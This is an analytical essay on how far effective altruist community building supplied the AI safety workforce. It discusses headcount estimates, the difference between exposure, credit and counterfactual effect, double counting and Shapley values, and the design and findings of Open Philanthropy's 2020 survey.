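# How much effective altruist community building supplied the AI safety workforce: the surveys and what they show

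## What it means to say that effective altruism supplied the workforce

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a body of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. It took shape around 2010 among people who wanted to know which charities achieve the most per pound or dollar. Some of them came to think that advanced AI might kill or disempower everyone, and that hardly anyone was working to prevent it. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with roots in the movement, has treated AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, according to its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*.

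EA community building means drawing people into EA and helping them act on its ideas. Organisers run student and city groups, hold conferences, advise people on careers and write. Funders often use a wider term, capacity building, for anything that increases the number or skill of people working on a problem. A university reading course on AI risk counts, whoever runs it and whether or not it carries the EA name. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of EA community building. It surveyed people in and around the field in 2020 and 2023 about what had influenced them.

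The AI safety workforce consists of people paid to reduce severe risks from AI. Some do technical research on how to test, understand or control AI systems. Others work on policy or in supporting roles such as management and grantmaking.

People in the movement often link its community building to this workforce fairly confidently. *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* (Acelas, 2025) gives a typical account. Before 2016, writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for worrying about AI. From about 2016 to 2021, EA conferences, university groups and an introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, gathered interested people and gave them skills and contacts. From 2022, when AI became big news, training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, moved larger numbers into jobs. Acelas calls this story simplified and asks readers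 what it leaves out. It includes no counts. The workforce grew after the programmes began, but that could have happened whether EA supplied most of the workers or rather few of them.

### How many people work on AI safety

In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working on reducing existential risk from AI. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised the estimate to about 400 full-time equivalents, counting two half-time workers as one and including only direct work. For 2025, 80,000 Hours cites an analysis that estimated 1,100.

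That 2025 analysis listed about 70 organisations that do technical safety research and between 45 and 50 that work on policy, governance or advocacy. Its headcounts are guesses, based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published output, at how many full-time people worked on safety at each organisation. They add up to roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers.

A list like this can undercount or overcount. It includes 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where a staff member estimated 18, and 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. Readers had raised similar objections to the 2022 version, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. One of them said that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which has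 20 people in the 2025 list, had well under ten researchers focused on safety.

The people missing from the list probably matter more than these errors. 80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 is likely an undercount, because the analysis covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. It puts the number of people working on major AI risks at "a few thousand", though not all of them work on the danger of AI systems seeking power for themselves. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) gave the same rough figure in February. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, puts the number working on misalignment alone (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) at "thousands rather than tens of thousands". He says 80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates, which remain unpublished.

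Safety staff at AI companies are especially hard to count from outside. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March 2026 that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A summary of the column by the website Mentat gives a total of about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, with around 200 at OpenAI. The 2025 list had 25 people at OpenAI. Hiring is unlikely to explain an eightfold gap within months. Olson's column treats factual errors and harm to users' mental health as safety matters, so her figure probably includes many people whom a count of severe-risk researchers would leave out.

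The best available estimates put the AI safety workforce at about 1,100 people in 2025, counting only those at organisations that call their work AI safety, and at a few thousand in 2026 on a looser definition. The second estimate is an informed judgement with no published list to support it.

This uncertainty affects any statement about EA's share. If 600 workers had come through EA, they would make up 55% of a workforce of 1,100 but only 20% of a workforce of 3,000. The narrow definition probably also raises the share because people with EA ties founded or funded many of the organisations that use the label, while an academic who does similar work without the label is more likely to have entered the field another way.

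### Exposure, credit and counterfactual effect

Even with an agreed headcount, "EA supplied the workforce" can be a claim about at least three things. The first is exposure, or how many workers had contact with EA before or while entering the field. The second is credit, or how much of a career path a person attributes to EA. The third is counterfactual effect, or how what happened differs from what would have happened without EA.

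An invented example shows how far apart the answers can lie. Imagine a field with 100 staff.

- **Exposure: 60.** Sixty of the staff went to an EA talk, belonged to a group, spoke to an adviser or read EA writing on the way in.
- **Credit: 40.** An interviewer asks each of the 60 how much of their path into the field they put down to EA. Some answer 90%, others 20%, and the average is two thirds. Sixty people at two thirds each make 40 careers' worth of credit.
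- **Counterfactual effect: 15.** Fifteen of the 60 would be doing something else today if EA community building had never existed. The other 45 would have found the field anyway, through a doctorate in machine learning, a popular book or a friend.

A newspaper could report that EA supplied 60%, 40% or 15% of this workforce and have a real measurement behind each figure.

No fixed discount converts one of these numbers into another, because the credit people give may not match the counterfactual effect. A researcher may give half the credit to a student group that only confirmed a plan she already had, while her colleague may give 5% to a forwarded job advert without which he would have stayed in banking. The counterfactual effect can even exceed exposure, since someone who has never heard of EA may hold a job at an organisation that would not exist if EA organisers had not started it. A full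 count would also subtract any able people who stayed away because the field looked to them like a club for effective altruists.

The AI safety workforce can also grow when people whom EA recruited long ago move into it. Todd (2024), in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, summarised more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior people in the field, and reported that a big increase in AI safety staff came partly from a reallocation of effort. His example was Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to EA, which started a think tank on AI policy. Nearly all staff who move across will report exposure to EA, so a funder can learn little from their answers about whether this year's student groups are bringing new people into the field.

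"Without EA" can also mean several things. If one student group had never existed, its members could still have found an online course or a group at another university, so the loss might be small. If no EA community building had ever existed, those alternatives would be gone too. If EA as a whole had never existed, much of the money that pays safety researchers would have had to come from somewhere else. Timing also matters, because someone who would have joined three years later without EA would be missing from the field now but not permanently. And the employer might have hired someone equally good in that person's place, a problem known as replaceability.

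Surveys can estimate exposure and credit by asking people about their own lives. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, but respondents can guess at it, and researchers can compare them with similar people who did not have the same help.

### One career, claimed three times

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the usual definition of counterfactual impact as the value of the world with an agent minus the value of the world without that agent. This definition works well for one organisation at a time, but it causes problems when several organisations apply it to the same person and someone adds up the results.

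A hypothetical physics student, Priya, joins a discussion group on AI at her university's EA society. The organiser sends her to a career adviser, the adviser tells her about a research fellowship, and her mentor on the fellowship hires her. If every step was necessary, so that she would have become an engineer had any one been missing, then the student group, the adviser and the fellowship can each correctly say that she would not work in AI safety without them. Each records one career, so their annual reports count three careers in total, although only one person has joined the field.

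Each of the three programmes has calculated its own impact correctly, by comparing the real world with an imagined one in which it alone is missing and the other two carry on as before. But the results can't be added together, because each programme imagines a different world. If all three disappeared together, the field would lose only one researcher. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes the same puzzle with a donation. A woman hears about EA through Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and gives $1 million to charities that a second organisation recommends. The donor and both organisations were all necessary, so each of them can claim the whole million.

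The programmes' claims can add up to more people than work in the field. Suppose that 40 of the 100 staff in another invented field had careers like Priya's. Each of the three programmes could truthfully claim those 40 people, for a total of 120 careers in a workforce of 100. The overcount can be larger if programmes count everyone they have served. In the earlier example, EA made the difference for 15 people, but three programmes that had each served 50 of the 60 exposed staff would report a total of 150.

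The opposite error is also possible. If Priya had held offers from two fellowships, and either would have got her the job, she would still have got it after losing one of the offers. Each fellowship would then have a counterfactual effect of zero, even though she needed one of the two.

This mistake can lead a funder to overspend. Suppose a foundation will pay up to $50,000 to add one researcher to the field, and each of Priya's three programmes spent $30,000 on her. Each programme looks well worth funding on its own, but a foundation that paid for all three spent $90,000 on one researcher, well over its limit. The right calculation depends on which programmes would exist anyway. If the student group and the fellowship were already secure, and the foundation were deciding only whether to fund the adviser, it would be right to weigh $30,000 against the value of Priya's whole career.

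Sempere prefers to divide the credit by the Shapley value, a rule from the mathematics of cooperation. The rule takes every order in which the parties could have joined the effort, notes how much each party adds at the moment it joins, and averages. In Priya's case nothing is achieved until the last of the three programmes arrives. There are six possible orders, and each programme comes last in two of them, so each receives 2/6, or a third of a career. The shares now add up to one. (If Priya counts as a party, as she surely should, everyone gets a quarter.)

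The rule removes the double counting but requires a lot of information. With three programmes, someone would have to judge how Priya's career would have gone under each of the eight combinations of programmes being present or absent. A funder also often wants to know how much the field would lose if one programme closed, which fair shares don't measure. If the adviser closed and the other two programmes stayed open, the field would lose Priya entirely, even though the adviser's fair share is only a third.

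### Who wants the answer

Funders want to know how many people community building added because they choose between grants. In the invented field of 100 people, suppose community building cost $3 million. It then cost $50,000 for each of the 60 people exposed to EA, but $200,000 for each of the 15 it added. Judging a grant by the first figure can make it look like better value than it is.

The value of an added worker has gone up. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of new AI models, told Business Insider in 2026 that a lack of people limits AI safety research more than a lack of money, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff, could raise the funds to grow many times over, and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. This shortage strengthens the case for paying to bring people in. But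 a count of new entrants is an incomplete measure of supply, since many may not be able to do the jobs METR cannot fill.

Organisers of student groups can run a group about EA in general or one about AI risk. A general group spends much of its time on global poverty, animal welfare and other causes, and many of its members will never work on AI. An AI safety group focuses on AI risk from the start, but it may miss students who would only come to care about the subject after hearing EA's broader arguments. To choose well, organisers need to know how many people each kind of group adds to the AI safety field for the same effort.

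Critics who think AI safety draws on too narrow a group care most about exposure. If 60 of 100 staff have read the same books, attended the same conferences and depend on the same funder, they may overlook the same things, even if 45 of the 60 would have joined the field without EA's help.

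## Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey: who was asked and how answers were scored

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked a little over 200 people what had most increased the good they expected to do in their careers. Most did or were interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future. Some worked on AI risk, others on biosecurity or EA community building, and many had not yet chosen what to work on. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the foundation wanted to make better grants to support such people and increase their number. Asya Bergal writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that her team at the foundation also hoped to use this survey and a 2023 follow-up to evaluate grants it had already made.

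### How Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask

Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and community building to nominate others for the survey, and nobody could volunteer. Claire Zabel, who led its grantmaking in this area, then adjusted the list using her own judgement and the opinions of other advisers and staff.

The ideal nominee did longtermist work or was interested in it, and had a career that the advisers expected to do an unusual amount of good. The advisers' opinion of that career had also risen a lot since mid-2017. Finally, the nominee knew EA ideas or someone in the community well enough not to find a long, personal questionnaire strange. A few people on the final list did not meet all of these conditions. But by asking for familiarity with EA or a tie to its community, Open Philanthropy largely determined in advance how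 many respondents would report exposure to EA.

Nominators had two tests for an unusually valuable career. The first was whether they would personally spend at least a few hours a year to give the person a substantial, though not exceptional, amount of help. The second was whether they would give up a one-time donation of $150,000 to their second-favourite organisation to stop magic from barring the person from the field for life. Under the second test, a nominator who thinks the $150,000 would do a great deal of good at that organisation will nominate fewer people than one who thinks it would do little. Open Philanthropy expected nominators to interpret the tests differently and thought the resulting list was very noisy.

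The foundation preferred people whose promise had become clear since mid-2017 because it wanted to learn about recent programmes. This worked only partly, since someone could have joined a student group in 2013 and not been noticed by an adviser until 2018. On average, respondents had first heard of EA or related ideas in 2015, and the designers estimated that newcomers often took two to four years to become involved enough for an adviser to think of them. Rose believes most of the influences respondents described took effect between 2015 and 2018. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the training programmes that brought larger numbers into AI safety from 2022.

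Open Philanthropy sent 242 invitations, where possible from someone the recipient knew, and 217 people replied, or about 90%. Each could take $200 or have it sent to a charity. The invitation said the questions would take about two hours, but the survey's designers later guessed that three was more typical. The EA Survey of the same year, which anyone could fill in, took about 20 minutes and drew roughly ten times as many people.

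So few people declined that their absence can't have distorted the results much. They seemed somewhat more likely to come from the edge of the foundation's social network, and very busy people may have declined because the survey was long.

Some of the 217 respondents were outside the AI safety workforce, and some were not in any workforce. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, sorted them by the kind of work they seemed likely to aim for in the medium term. About 15% had clear interest or experience in two or more areas, and he often found his choice between them arguable. A large "unsure" group, which he attributed partly to respondents' youth, included some people who might never do longtermist work. A high score therefore shows that an influence helped a mixed group of researchers, organisers and promising students, but not how many of them ended up in AI safety.

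### Four measures of influence

The open questions came first. Respondents wrote a short account of how they had become involved. They then thought back to their teenage years and onwards, and noted anything that had raised the good they expected to do above what was normal for people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates. The instructions encouraged them to look beyond EA and to leave aside, for the moment, whether something else would have had the same effect. From their notes they picked the four factors that had mattered most. (About 20 people who had tested an early version picked five.)

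Open Philanthropy drew two measures from these answers. One, *top factor listings*, is an item's share of all picks. Respondents made 867 picks, and where one pick named two things, the designers usually counted each as half a listing. Every share is small because respondents also picked things like supportive families, medical school and a naturally open mind. Only about 38% of picks named a specific person or one of the organisations, writings and meeting places that Open Philanthropy was tracking.

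*Free-text mentions* are the percentage of respondents who mentioned an item anywhere in their answers to the open questions. One of the designers read all the responses and tagged them by hand. A book mentioned in passing counts as much as a job that changed the respondent's life.

Respondents next saw a list of 34 influences, including 80,000 Hours, local EA groups, OpenAI, LessWrong (an online forum about reasoning and AI), and the writings of Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer. Open Philanthropy had defined "EA and EA-adjacent" ideas broadly, to include longtermism, work on global catastrophes and much of LessWrong's writing about improving the world. Some of the listed influences are therefore not EA community building.

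For *top influence listings*, respondents named up to three items that had helped them most, and Open Philanthropy calculated each item's share of the total. Respondents could write in items not on the list, but only 6% of the answers were write-ins.

*Impact points* used more of the data. Respondents rated how far each of the 34 influences had helped or hindered their positive impact. "Slightly helped" scored 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, and the three degrees of hindrance scored −1, −3 and −10. A respondent could use each of the two extreme ratings for at most three influences. If someone chose more than one rating for the same influence, its score was the average, so "slightly hindered" and "helped" together gave (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point.

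The designers added up each influence's points and divided by the points for all influences together. In symbols, the share of influence *j* is

Σᵢ wᵢrᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ Σᵢ wᵢrᵢₖ

where rᵢⱼ is the score that respondent *i* gave influence *j*, wᵢ is that respondent's weight, and *k* runs over all the influences. In the unweighted version every weight is 1.

### Giving some careers more weight

The weights were guesses at how much good each respondent's career would do. Two respondents with weights of 50 together counted as much as one with a weight of 100. One adviser gave each of the 217 respondents an initial weight based on their career plans and comments from colleagues who knew them. Other advisers substituted their own figures where they disagreed, and Open Philanthropy put the results on a common scale and averaged them. Most weights were below 100, and a few were far above it. Open Philanthropy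 gave the same weight to all six respondents who worked there or had close ties to it, to avoid awkwardness.

An invented example shows what weighting can do. Three people rate two influences, a student group and an AI company.

| Respondent | Weight | Student group | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | slightly helped: 1 | helped a lot: 10 |
| Ben | 20 | helped a lot: 10 | no interaction: 0 |
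| Chloe | 20 | slightly hindered and helped: 1 | hindered: −3 |
| Unweighted points | | 12 (63%) | 7 (37%) |
| Weighted points | | 320 (25%) | 940 (75%) |

The student group is well ahead without weights, but the company gets three quarters of the weighted points, nearly all because of Ana. The company's weighted share would fall to 67% if "helped a lot" were worth 5 points instead of 10.

The real data showed a similar pattern for OpenAI. It scored very well on the weighted measures and much less well on the unweighted ones, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that OpenAI had increased their impact. They may have been right, but a company can increase the impact of a researcher whom somebody else brought into the field, and impact points don't distinguish between these two contributions.

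The weights made only a moderate difference for most other influences. A harder problem is that the people who set them included members of a panel that, according to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, also voted on how much money several of the foundation's largest EA grantees should get. An adviser who thinks highly of an organisation may well think highly of the people who came through it, in which case the weighted scores would partly reflect what the committee already believed.

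To check the weights, the designers left out everyone with a weight of 25 or less, about 30% of respondents, and the main results hardly changed. This offers some reassurance about the weights given to people the advisers barely knew. It doesn't address the possibility that the advisers overrated people they knew well, and Open Philanthropy noted that those who had been in the field longest tended to get the highest weights.

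### How the question changed the answer

Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second among the influences when respondents saw the list, but 13th and 15th on the two measures from open questions. Local EA groups ranked first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, on the weighted measures from open questions, but fourth or seventh on the weighted measures from the list.

The survey's designers advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's own ranking. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy would read their answers with their names attached, and some probably wanted to be polite to a funder. Others may have been giving it credit for funding other items on the list. That would be reasonable, but it leads to the same double counting as in Priya's case, since a student group and the foundation that funds it can both receive points for the same career.

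Some respondents also contradicted themselves. The designers looked closely at 50 of them and found that about 20% had named an organisation, piece of writing or meeting place among their top factors, but later passed it over for another that they had not named. For example, a woman might list her student group, but not 80,000 Hours, among the four most important factors in her life, and then list 80,000 Hours, but not the group, among her top three influences.

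It is unclear why this happens. People who see a familiar name and have to say how much it helped them may instead answer an easier question, whether they like it, which would favour well-known and well-liked organisations. But a list can also remind people of help they had forgotten, as they easily might three hours into a questionnaire about their whole lives. The designers were more suspicious of the prompted answers, because a prompt can suggest an answer, but they couldn't say which set was more accurate. Even the answers to the open questions weren't fully unprompted, because everyone knew the survey was about EA.

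The unprompted measures have their own weakness in that they rest on few answers. In the unweighted top factor listings, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, came third. The Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, came fourth, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford came fifth. Each was listed by fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents, so the order could have changed if a handful of people had remembered their lives a little differently.

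The designers recommended giving all four measures about equal weight. That is sensible for ranking influences when nobody knows which measure is best, though it doesn't remove an error that two of the four share. The open questions seem clearly better for judging how much credit EA deserves overall, because impact points only divide credit among the items on the list (plus a few write-ins), and the shares always add up to 100%. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all believed that their parents had mattered ten times as much as the student group and the company together, the table above would look the same.

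### What the sample can support

The survey can't show what share of the AI safety workforce came through EA, because the share among respondents depends heavily on whom the nominators knew. They knew many people with EA ties and probably far fewer without them.

In the earlier example, 60 of the field's 100 staff had contact with EA on the way in. Suppose the nominators know five in six of those 60 people but only one in eight of the other 40. They would nominate 50 people with EA contact and 5 without, and 91% of the sample would report exposure. If only 30 of the 100 had any contact, the same rates would yield 25 nominees with contact and about 9 without, and about 74% of the sample would still report exposure. Even with a perfect response rate, nobody could work back from the sample to the field without knowing how many people outside their own circle the nominators had missed, and that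 number is unknown.

The data also come mainly from success stories and contain very little about people who set out towards longtermist work and turned away, or who might have started under other conditions. Rose calls this a big limitation. The survey could include people whom EA partly put off, but not those it drove away entirely. This makes the low level of reported harm hard to interpret. For all but a few of the 34 influences, less than 10% of the points came from hindrance. A workshop that helped ten people into the field and put ten others off it would score the same on this measure as one that helped ten and put off nobody.

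Some of the nominators worked at organisations that respondents would later rate. A nominator at a career-advice charity is likely to think of promising people whom the charity has advised, which will raise its score even if every respondent answers honestly. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the nominators' jobs as a possible source of bias. Leaders of several rated organisations, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, also advised on the questionnaire, and their knowledge probably improved the questions. Open Philanthropy urged respondents to be frank and said that criticism based on a gut feeling was welcome, but people who might later apply to it for a grant still had a reason to hold back.

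Rose reports no tests of statistical significance, because no question had more than 217 answers and many had fewer. A reader replied that the survey had more statistical power than this suggests, because each respondent rated many influences. If 200 people each rated ten items, they would supply 2,000 ratings, and an analyst could adjust for some people giving higher marks than others. The reader is right about comparisons between influences, since a respondent who gives high marks to everything raises both scores and the effect mostly cancels out. But the ratings would still describe only the 200 people who gave them.

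The reader also thought that the survey had reached a very large proportion of its target population, which was small. Rose makes much the same point, and it is fair if the population means promising people with EA ties whom the foundation's advisers knew. That population excludes, for example, a machine-learning professor who took up AI safety without ever meeting any of these people.

A later forum comment, *How to interpret the EA Survey and Open Phil EA/LT Survey*, provides one outside check on the nominators' choices. It says that the two surveys give very similar results when the EA Survey, which was open, is limited to highly engaged longtermists. This suggests that the nominators did not pick a very unusual set of people from within the movement. The comparison can't correct for the missing outsiders, because the EA Survey is also a survey of people in the movement. The comment also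 warns that some decision-makers have relied on plain factual mistakes about the surveys.

Comparisons between influences on these 217 people are more reliable. If an influence scores near the top on all four measures, with and without weights, the result is unlikely to be due to the wording of one question or a few heavily weighted respondents. Such a result shows that people the funder thought promising gave the influence a lot of credit. It is weaker evidence about which programme a funder should expand, because the scores don't account for what each influence cost or how many people it reached. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because Open Philanthropy kept the weights private and published only the ten highest scorers on each measure, fearing that readers would judge the low scorers more harshly than the evidence allowed.

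## What the 2020 survey found

The 217 people who answered Open Philanthropy's survey were mostly young, highly educated and close to EA. Rose reports that 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one, and that 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Of the respondents, 61% had attended one of the world's top 15 universities, and 44% had done so as undergraduates, compared with about 15% of people who took the open EA Survey in 2019.

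Three of Rose's categories of work concerned AI: technical research, policy, and other AI work, including forecasting and other jobs at AI companies. He gives no combined percentage for the three in the text. The published results don't separate the answers of respondents in these categories, so applying the results to AI safety requires assuming that they answered like the other respondents.

Respondents rated themselves as much more engaged with EA than the people who took that year's open EA Survey. Open Philanthropy also asked how satisfied they were with the EA community itself, rather than neighbouring communities, and said that anyone without much of a relationship to it could skip the question. The average answer was roughly 7.5 out of 10. About 90% answered, so nearly everyone in the sample seems to have had some tie to EA. Because the nominators had looked for such people, this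 is weak evidence about the field. The answers about credit are more interesting, because people who all know EA well can still disagree about how much it did for them.

### Nearly half of the top factors

About 45–50% of the 867 top factors that respondents picked had a clear link to EA or closely related ideas. The rest included family, schooling and temperament.

Specific people or listed items made up 38% of picks. Open Philanthropy added another 11% that were vaguer but still depended on EA or related ideas, such as "EA community" or conversations about AI that those ideas had plainly shaped, bringing the total to 49%. It then subtracted between 0 and 5 percentage points because a few of the named people probably had nothing to do with EA.

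The result is a share of picks, not of people. Suppose 100 people make four picks each. EA factors would get 50% of the picks if everyone named two of them, but also if half the people named four and the other half named none. The survey's actual figure is consistent with anything from a little over 40% of respondents to all of them having named at least one EA factor.

It also counts every pick equally, whether the factor changed the course of a career or gave a small push to an existing plan. Later in the questionnaire, Open Philanthropy asked whether another event would have had a similar effect without a given factor. Those answers would be direct evidence on the counterfactual, but the published results give no figures for them.

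At most, the 45–50% figure shows how respondents assigned credit. Promising people known to the funder's circle credited EA and related communities with roughly half of what had set them apart from their peers. That is a large share for a movement about a decade old, given that parents, schools and temperament also played a part.

### Organisations, people and writings

Open Philanthropy divided the 38% of picks that named a person or a listed item into four kinds. The right-hand column shows Open Philanthropy's rounded share for each kind, converted to a share of all 867 picks.

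| | Share of these picks | Share of all picks |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 40% | about 15% |
| Specific people | 30% | about 12% |
| Books, blogs and other writings | 15% | about 6% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10% | about 4% |

"Specific people" covers direct contact, such as advice or an introduction. By this measure, a few individuals did as much for respondents as whole organisations. But the split between people and organisations partly reflects a choice about how to assign credit. When a respondent picked career coaching from 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy usually gave half the credit to the charity and half to the coach.

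If specific people are left out, organisations got about 60–70% of the credit across the different measures, writings 20–30%, and groups and platforms 10–20%. Rose also found that respondents named EA groups among their top factors far more often than anything else on the list of 34. This is compatible with the low share for groups because the list combined all EA groups into one entry but gave each of many organisations, such as 80,000 Hours, its own.

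### The influences that scored well

Seven influences did well on most of the measures:

- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism, mostly through its conferences
- local and university EA groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute
- the writings of Nick Bostrom
- the writings of Peter Singer
- the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on reasoning and AI drew the first readers to LessWrong

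Rose puts OpenAI, the Center for Applied Rationality and LessWrong in a second tier. They matched the first seven on some measures but scored well below them on others.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found partly similar results. When asked what had most helped them to have a positive impact, 38.7% of respondents cited personal contacts, 37.1% the 80,000 Hours website and 25.6% EA groups. But 32.1% cited GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health and appears in neither of Rose's tiers. This difference is unsurprising because the EA Survey covers the whole movement, while the other survey targets people interested in the long-run future.

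Open Philanthropy's list seems to have missed little. The least expected of the open answers was *Wait But Why*, a popular blog with a long post on superintelligence, which was important to only a few respondents.

The scores were also closer together than Open Philanthropy had expected. Before the survey, it had thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts did more than a hundred times as much good as the others. The highest-scoring effort received about 40 times as many impact points as the lowest-scoring one, and none received more than 10% of the total.

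I would not read too much into the 40-fold gap between the top and bottom scores, because the scoring compresses differences. "Helped a lot" was worth only ten times as much as "slightly helped", so a respondent whose life was redirected by a fellowship could score it at most ten times as high as a useful blog post. Open Philanthropy had also chosen the 34 items because it thought they might matter, which excluded most of the ineffective ones. The scores also ignore cost. If the top scorer had spent a third as much as the bottom one, it would have done 120 times as much per dollar.

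### Which groups got the credit

Of the 217 respondents, 155 had had some contact with a local group, and they mentioned 66 groups in total. Most were EA groups at universities or in cities, but Rose also counted a few with a single topic, such as an AI safety reading group. He left out rationalist community meetups, which had their own entry on the list. Because the typical group had only a couple of respondents, Rose gave most results for sets of groups. The sets in this table overlap.

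| | Unweighted points | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-scoring groups | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
| Groups at top-15 universities | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

Four universities account for about half of the credit that groups received. The groups at the other 11 top universities shared 12% of the unweighted points and 8% of the weighted ones. Rose thought this might mean that groups at places like Princeton and MIT could do much more, or could have done so in the past.

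He also pointed out that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard were much older, while some at other top universities began in 2016 or later. A group that first met in 2017 had very little time to find a student and help her progress enough for one of the funder's advisers to notice her by 2020.

A group's high score may partly reflect the students its university attracts. A group at Stanford, for example, can draw on students who would have had good careers anyway. Oxford was a special case because it housed the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, which studies how to do the most good. Rose thinks these institutes partly explain why so many respondents did graduate work there. Some of these respondents may have joined the local group after deciding to do longtermist work.

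Rose reports where respondents took their undergraduate degrees but does not adjust for the size of each university. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT, compared with 8% at Oxford and 8% at Cambridge. MIT had only about 4,500 undergraduates in 2019, while Oxford and Cambridge had about 12,000 each, so an MIT undergraduate was roughly twice as likely to end up in the survey as one at Oxford or Cambridge. Yale's rate was similar to MIT's, and Harvard's and Stanford's were similar to those of Oxford and Cambridge.

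The four universities with the high-scoring groups had the lower rates. They should have had the higher ones if a strong EA group were the main thing that brought able students into this work. The comparison is crude, because 7% of 217 is about 15 people and MIT teaches an unusually large number of students suited to technical research on AI. It can't show that groups had no effect, but it does suggest that many promising students entered the field by other routes.

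A fair number of respondents had started or run the groups they credited, and some said that organising was how the group had helped them. A student who starts an EA society is presumably keen on EA already, so the society can't have recruited him, though running it for two years may well have turned an interest into a career. Impact points do not distinguish him from a first-year who came to a meeting with no interest in EA. Rose does not say how many of the 155 were founders or organisers, and a count would help a good deal in judging what groups add.

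### When people first heard of EA

The median respondent first came across EA or related ideas at 20, and 27% had done so by 18. A friend, relative or other personal contact played some part in 36% of cases, according to Open Philanthropy. No one was recorded as introducing more than two respondents, so the sample was not the work of a few recruiters. About 4% first met the ideas in a class at school or university, and about 2% through a podcast.

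The median year was 2015, two to four years before most respondents came to the advisers' attention. A reader of Open Philanthropy's account of its methods replied that this was to be expected. In EA Survey data, only about 25% of the most highly engaged people and 20% of employees of EA organisations had joined after 2017.

Because of this delay, 80,000 Hours may have earned its high ranking with advice it had since stopped giving, and even a good programme that began in 2018 would have scored badly. The delay also limits how quickly a funder can learn from such surveys, since many of the people a new grant reaches would not appear in them for another two to four years.

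Asya Bergal thinks that before 2023 many more of the people doing important AI safety work came in through EA, and that people now more often discover AI safety directly. If she is right, the 2020 results describe a period when EA was an unusually important route into the field.

Respondents would have liked to start earlier. On average, they said the best age to have heard of these ideas was about 16, and many said that knowing about EA before university would have affected what they studied. Open Philanthropy warns that committed people may misremember how receptive they were as teenagers. Still, the answers suggest that part of EA's effect may be on when people start and what they train in, even for those who would have entered the field anyway.

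### Do rationalist influences count as EA?

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who want to reason better and have long worried about AI. It grew up around LessWrong and Yudkowsky's essays, and it shares many members, friendships and funders with EA. Open Philanthropy's broad definition of "EA-adjacent" included part of rationalist thought, so the 45–50% covers EA and related movements together. EA's own share of that figure depends on where one draws the line between them.

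The public results do not separate rationalist influences from the rest of the 45–50%, so I can only roughly estimate the effect of leaving them out. Open Philanthropy classed 10 of the 34 influences (29%) as rationalist or close to it. If rationalist influences also made up 29% of the picks linked to EA and its neighbours, leaving them out would cut the total to about 32–35%. If they made up half, it would fall to about 22–25%. The 29% share seems more plausible to me, since only one of the seven strongest influences, Yudkowsky's writing, is clearly rationalist. It could still be too low, because the Center for Applied Rationality and LessWrong make up most of the second tier.

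A stricter reader might also exclude Bostrom, his institute and Singer. Bostrom and his institute worked on threats to humanity's survival, an academic subject in its own right, and Singer wrote his most famous essays on what the rich owe the poor decades before anyone spoke of effective altruism. Without them and Yudkowsky, the seven are reduced to 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the local groups. These are the three that fit the ordinary meaning of EA community building, and they include some of the highest scorers. The narrow definition reduces EA's share of the credit a good deal but doesn't make it small.

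Respondents reported negative feelings and negative effects more often for rationalist influences than for others, but some rationalist organisations and writings were well liked. By respondents' account, several of these influences did a lot of good on balance, though they put some people off.

There is also some evidence that the two were separate ways in. Thirteen respondents, or 6%, said they had found two clusters of ideas independently, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and only later learned that they were connected. Open Philanthropy had not really asked about this and guessed that the true number was much higher. Such a person might have reached AI safety through LessWrong even if there had been no EA groups.

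*(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024) is a fundraising appeal from Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong. It presents Lightcone as serving "the rationality and AI safety communities" and describes 80,000 Hours and the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, as more centrally associated with EA.

The narrower count is better for judging what EA community building supplied. Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of AI before EA had a name, so a funder can't treat his essays as evidence for paying a student organiser at Cambridge. A critic who worries that AI safety recruits from one small social world should use the wider count, because to an outsider the two movements seem to contain much the same people.

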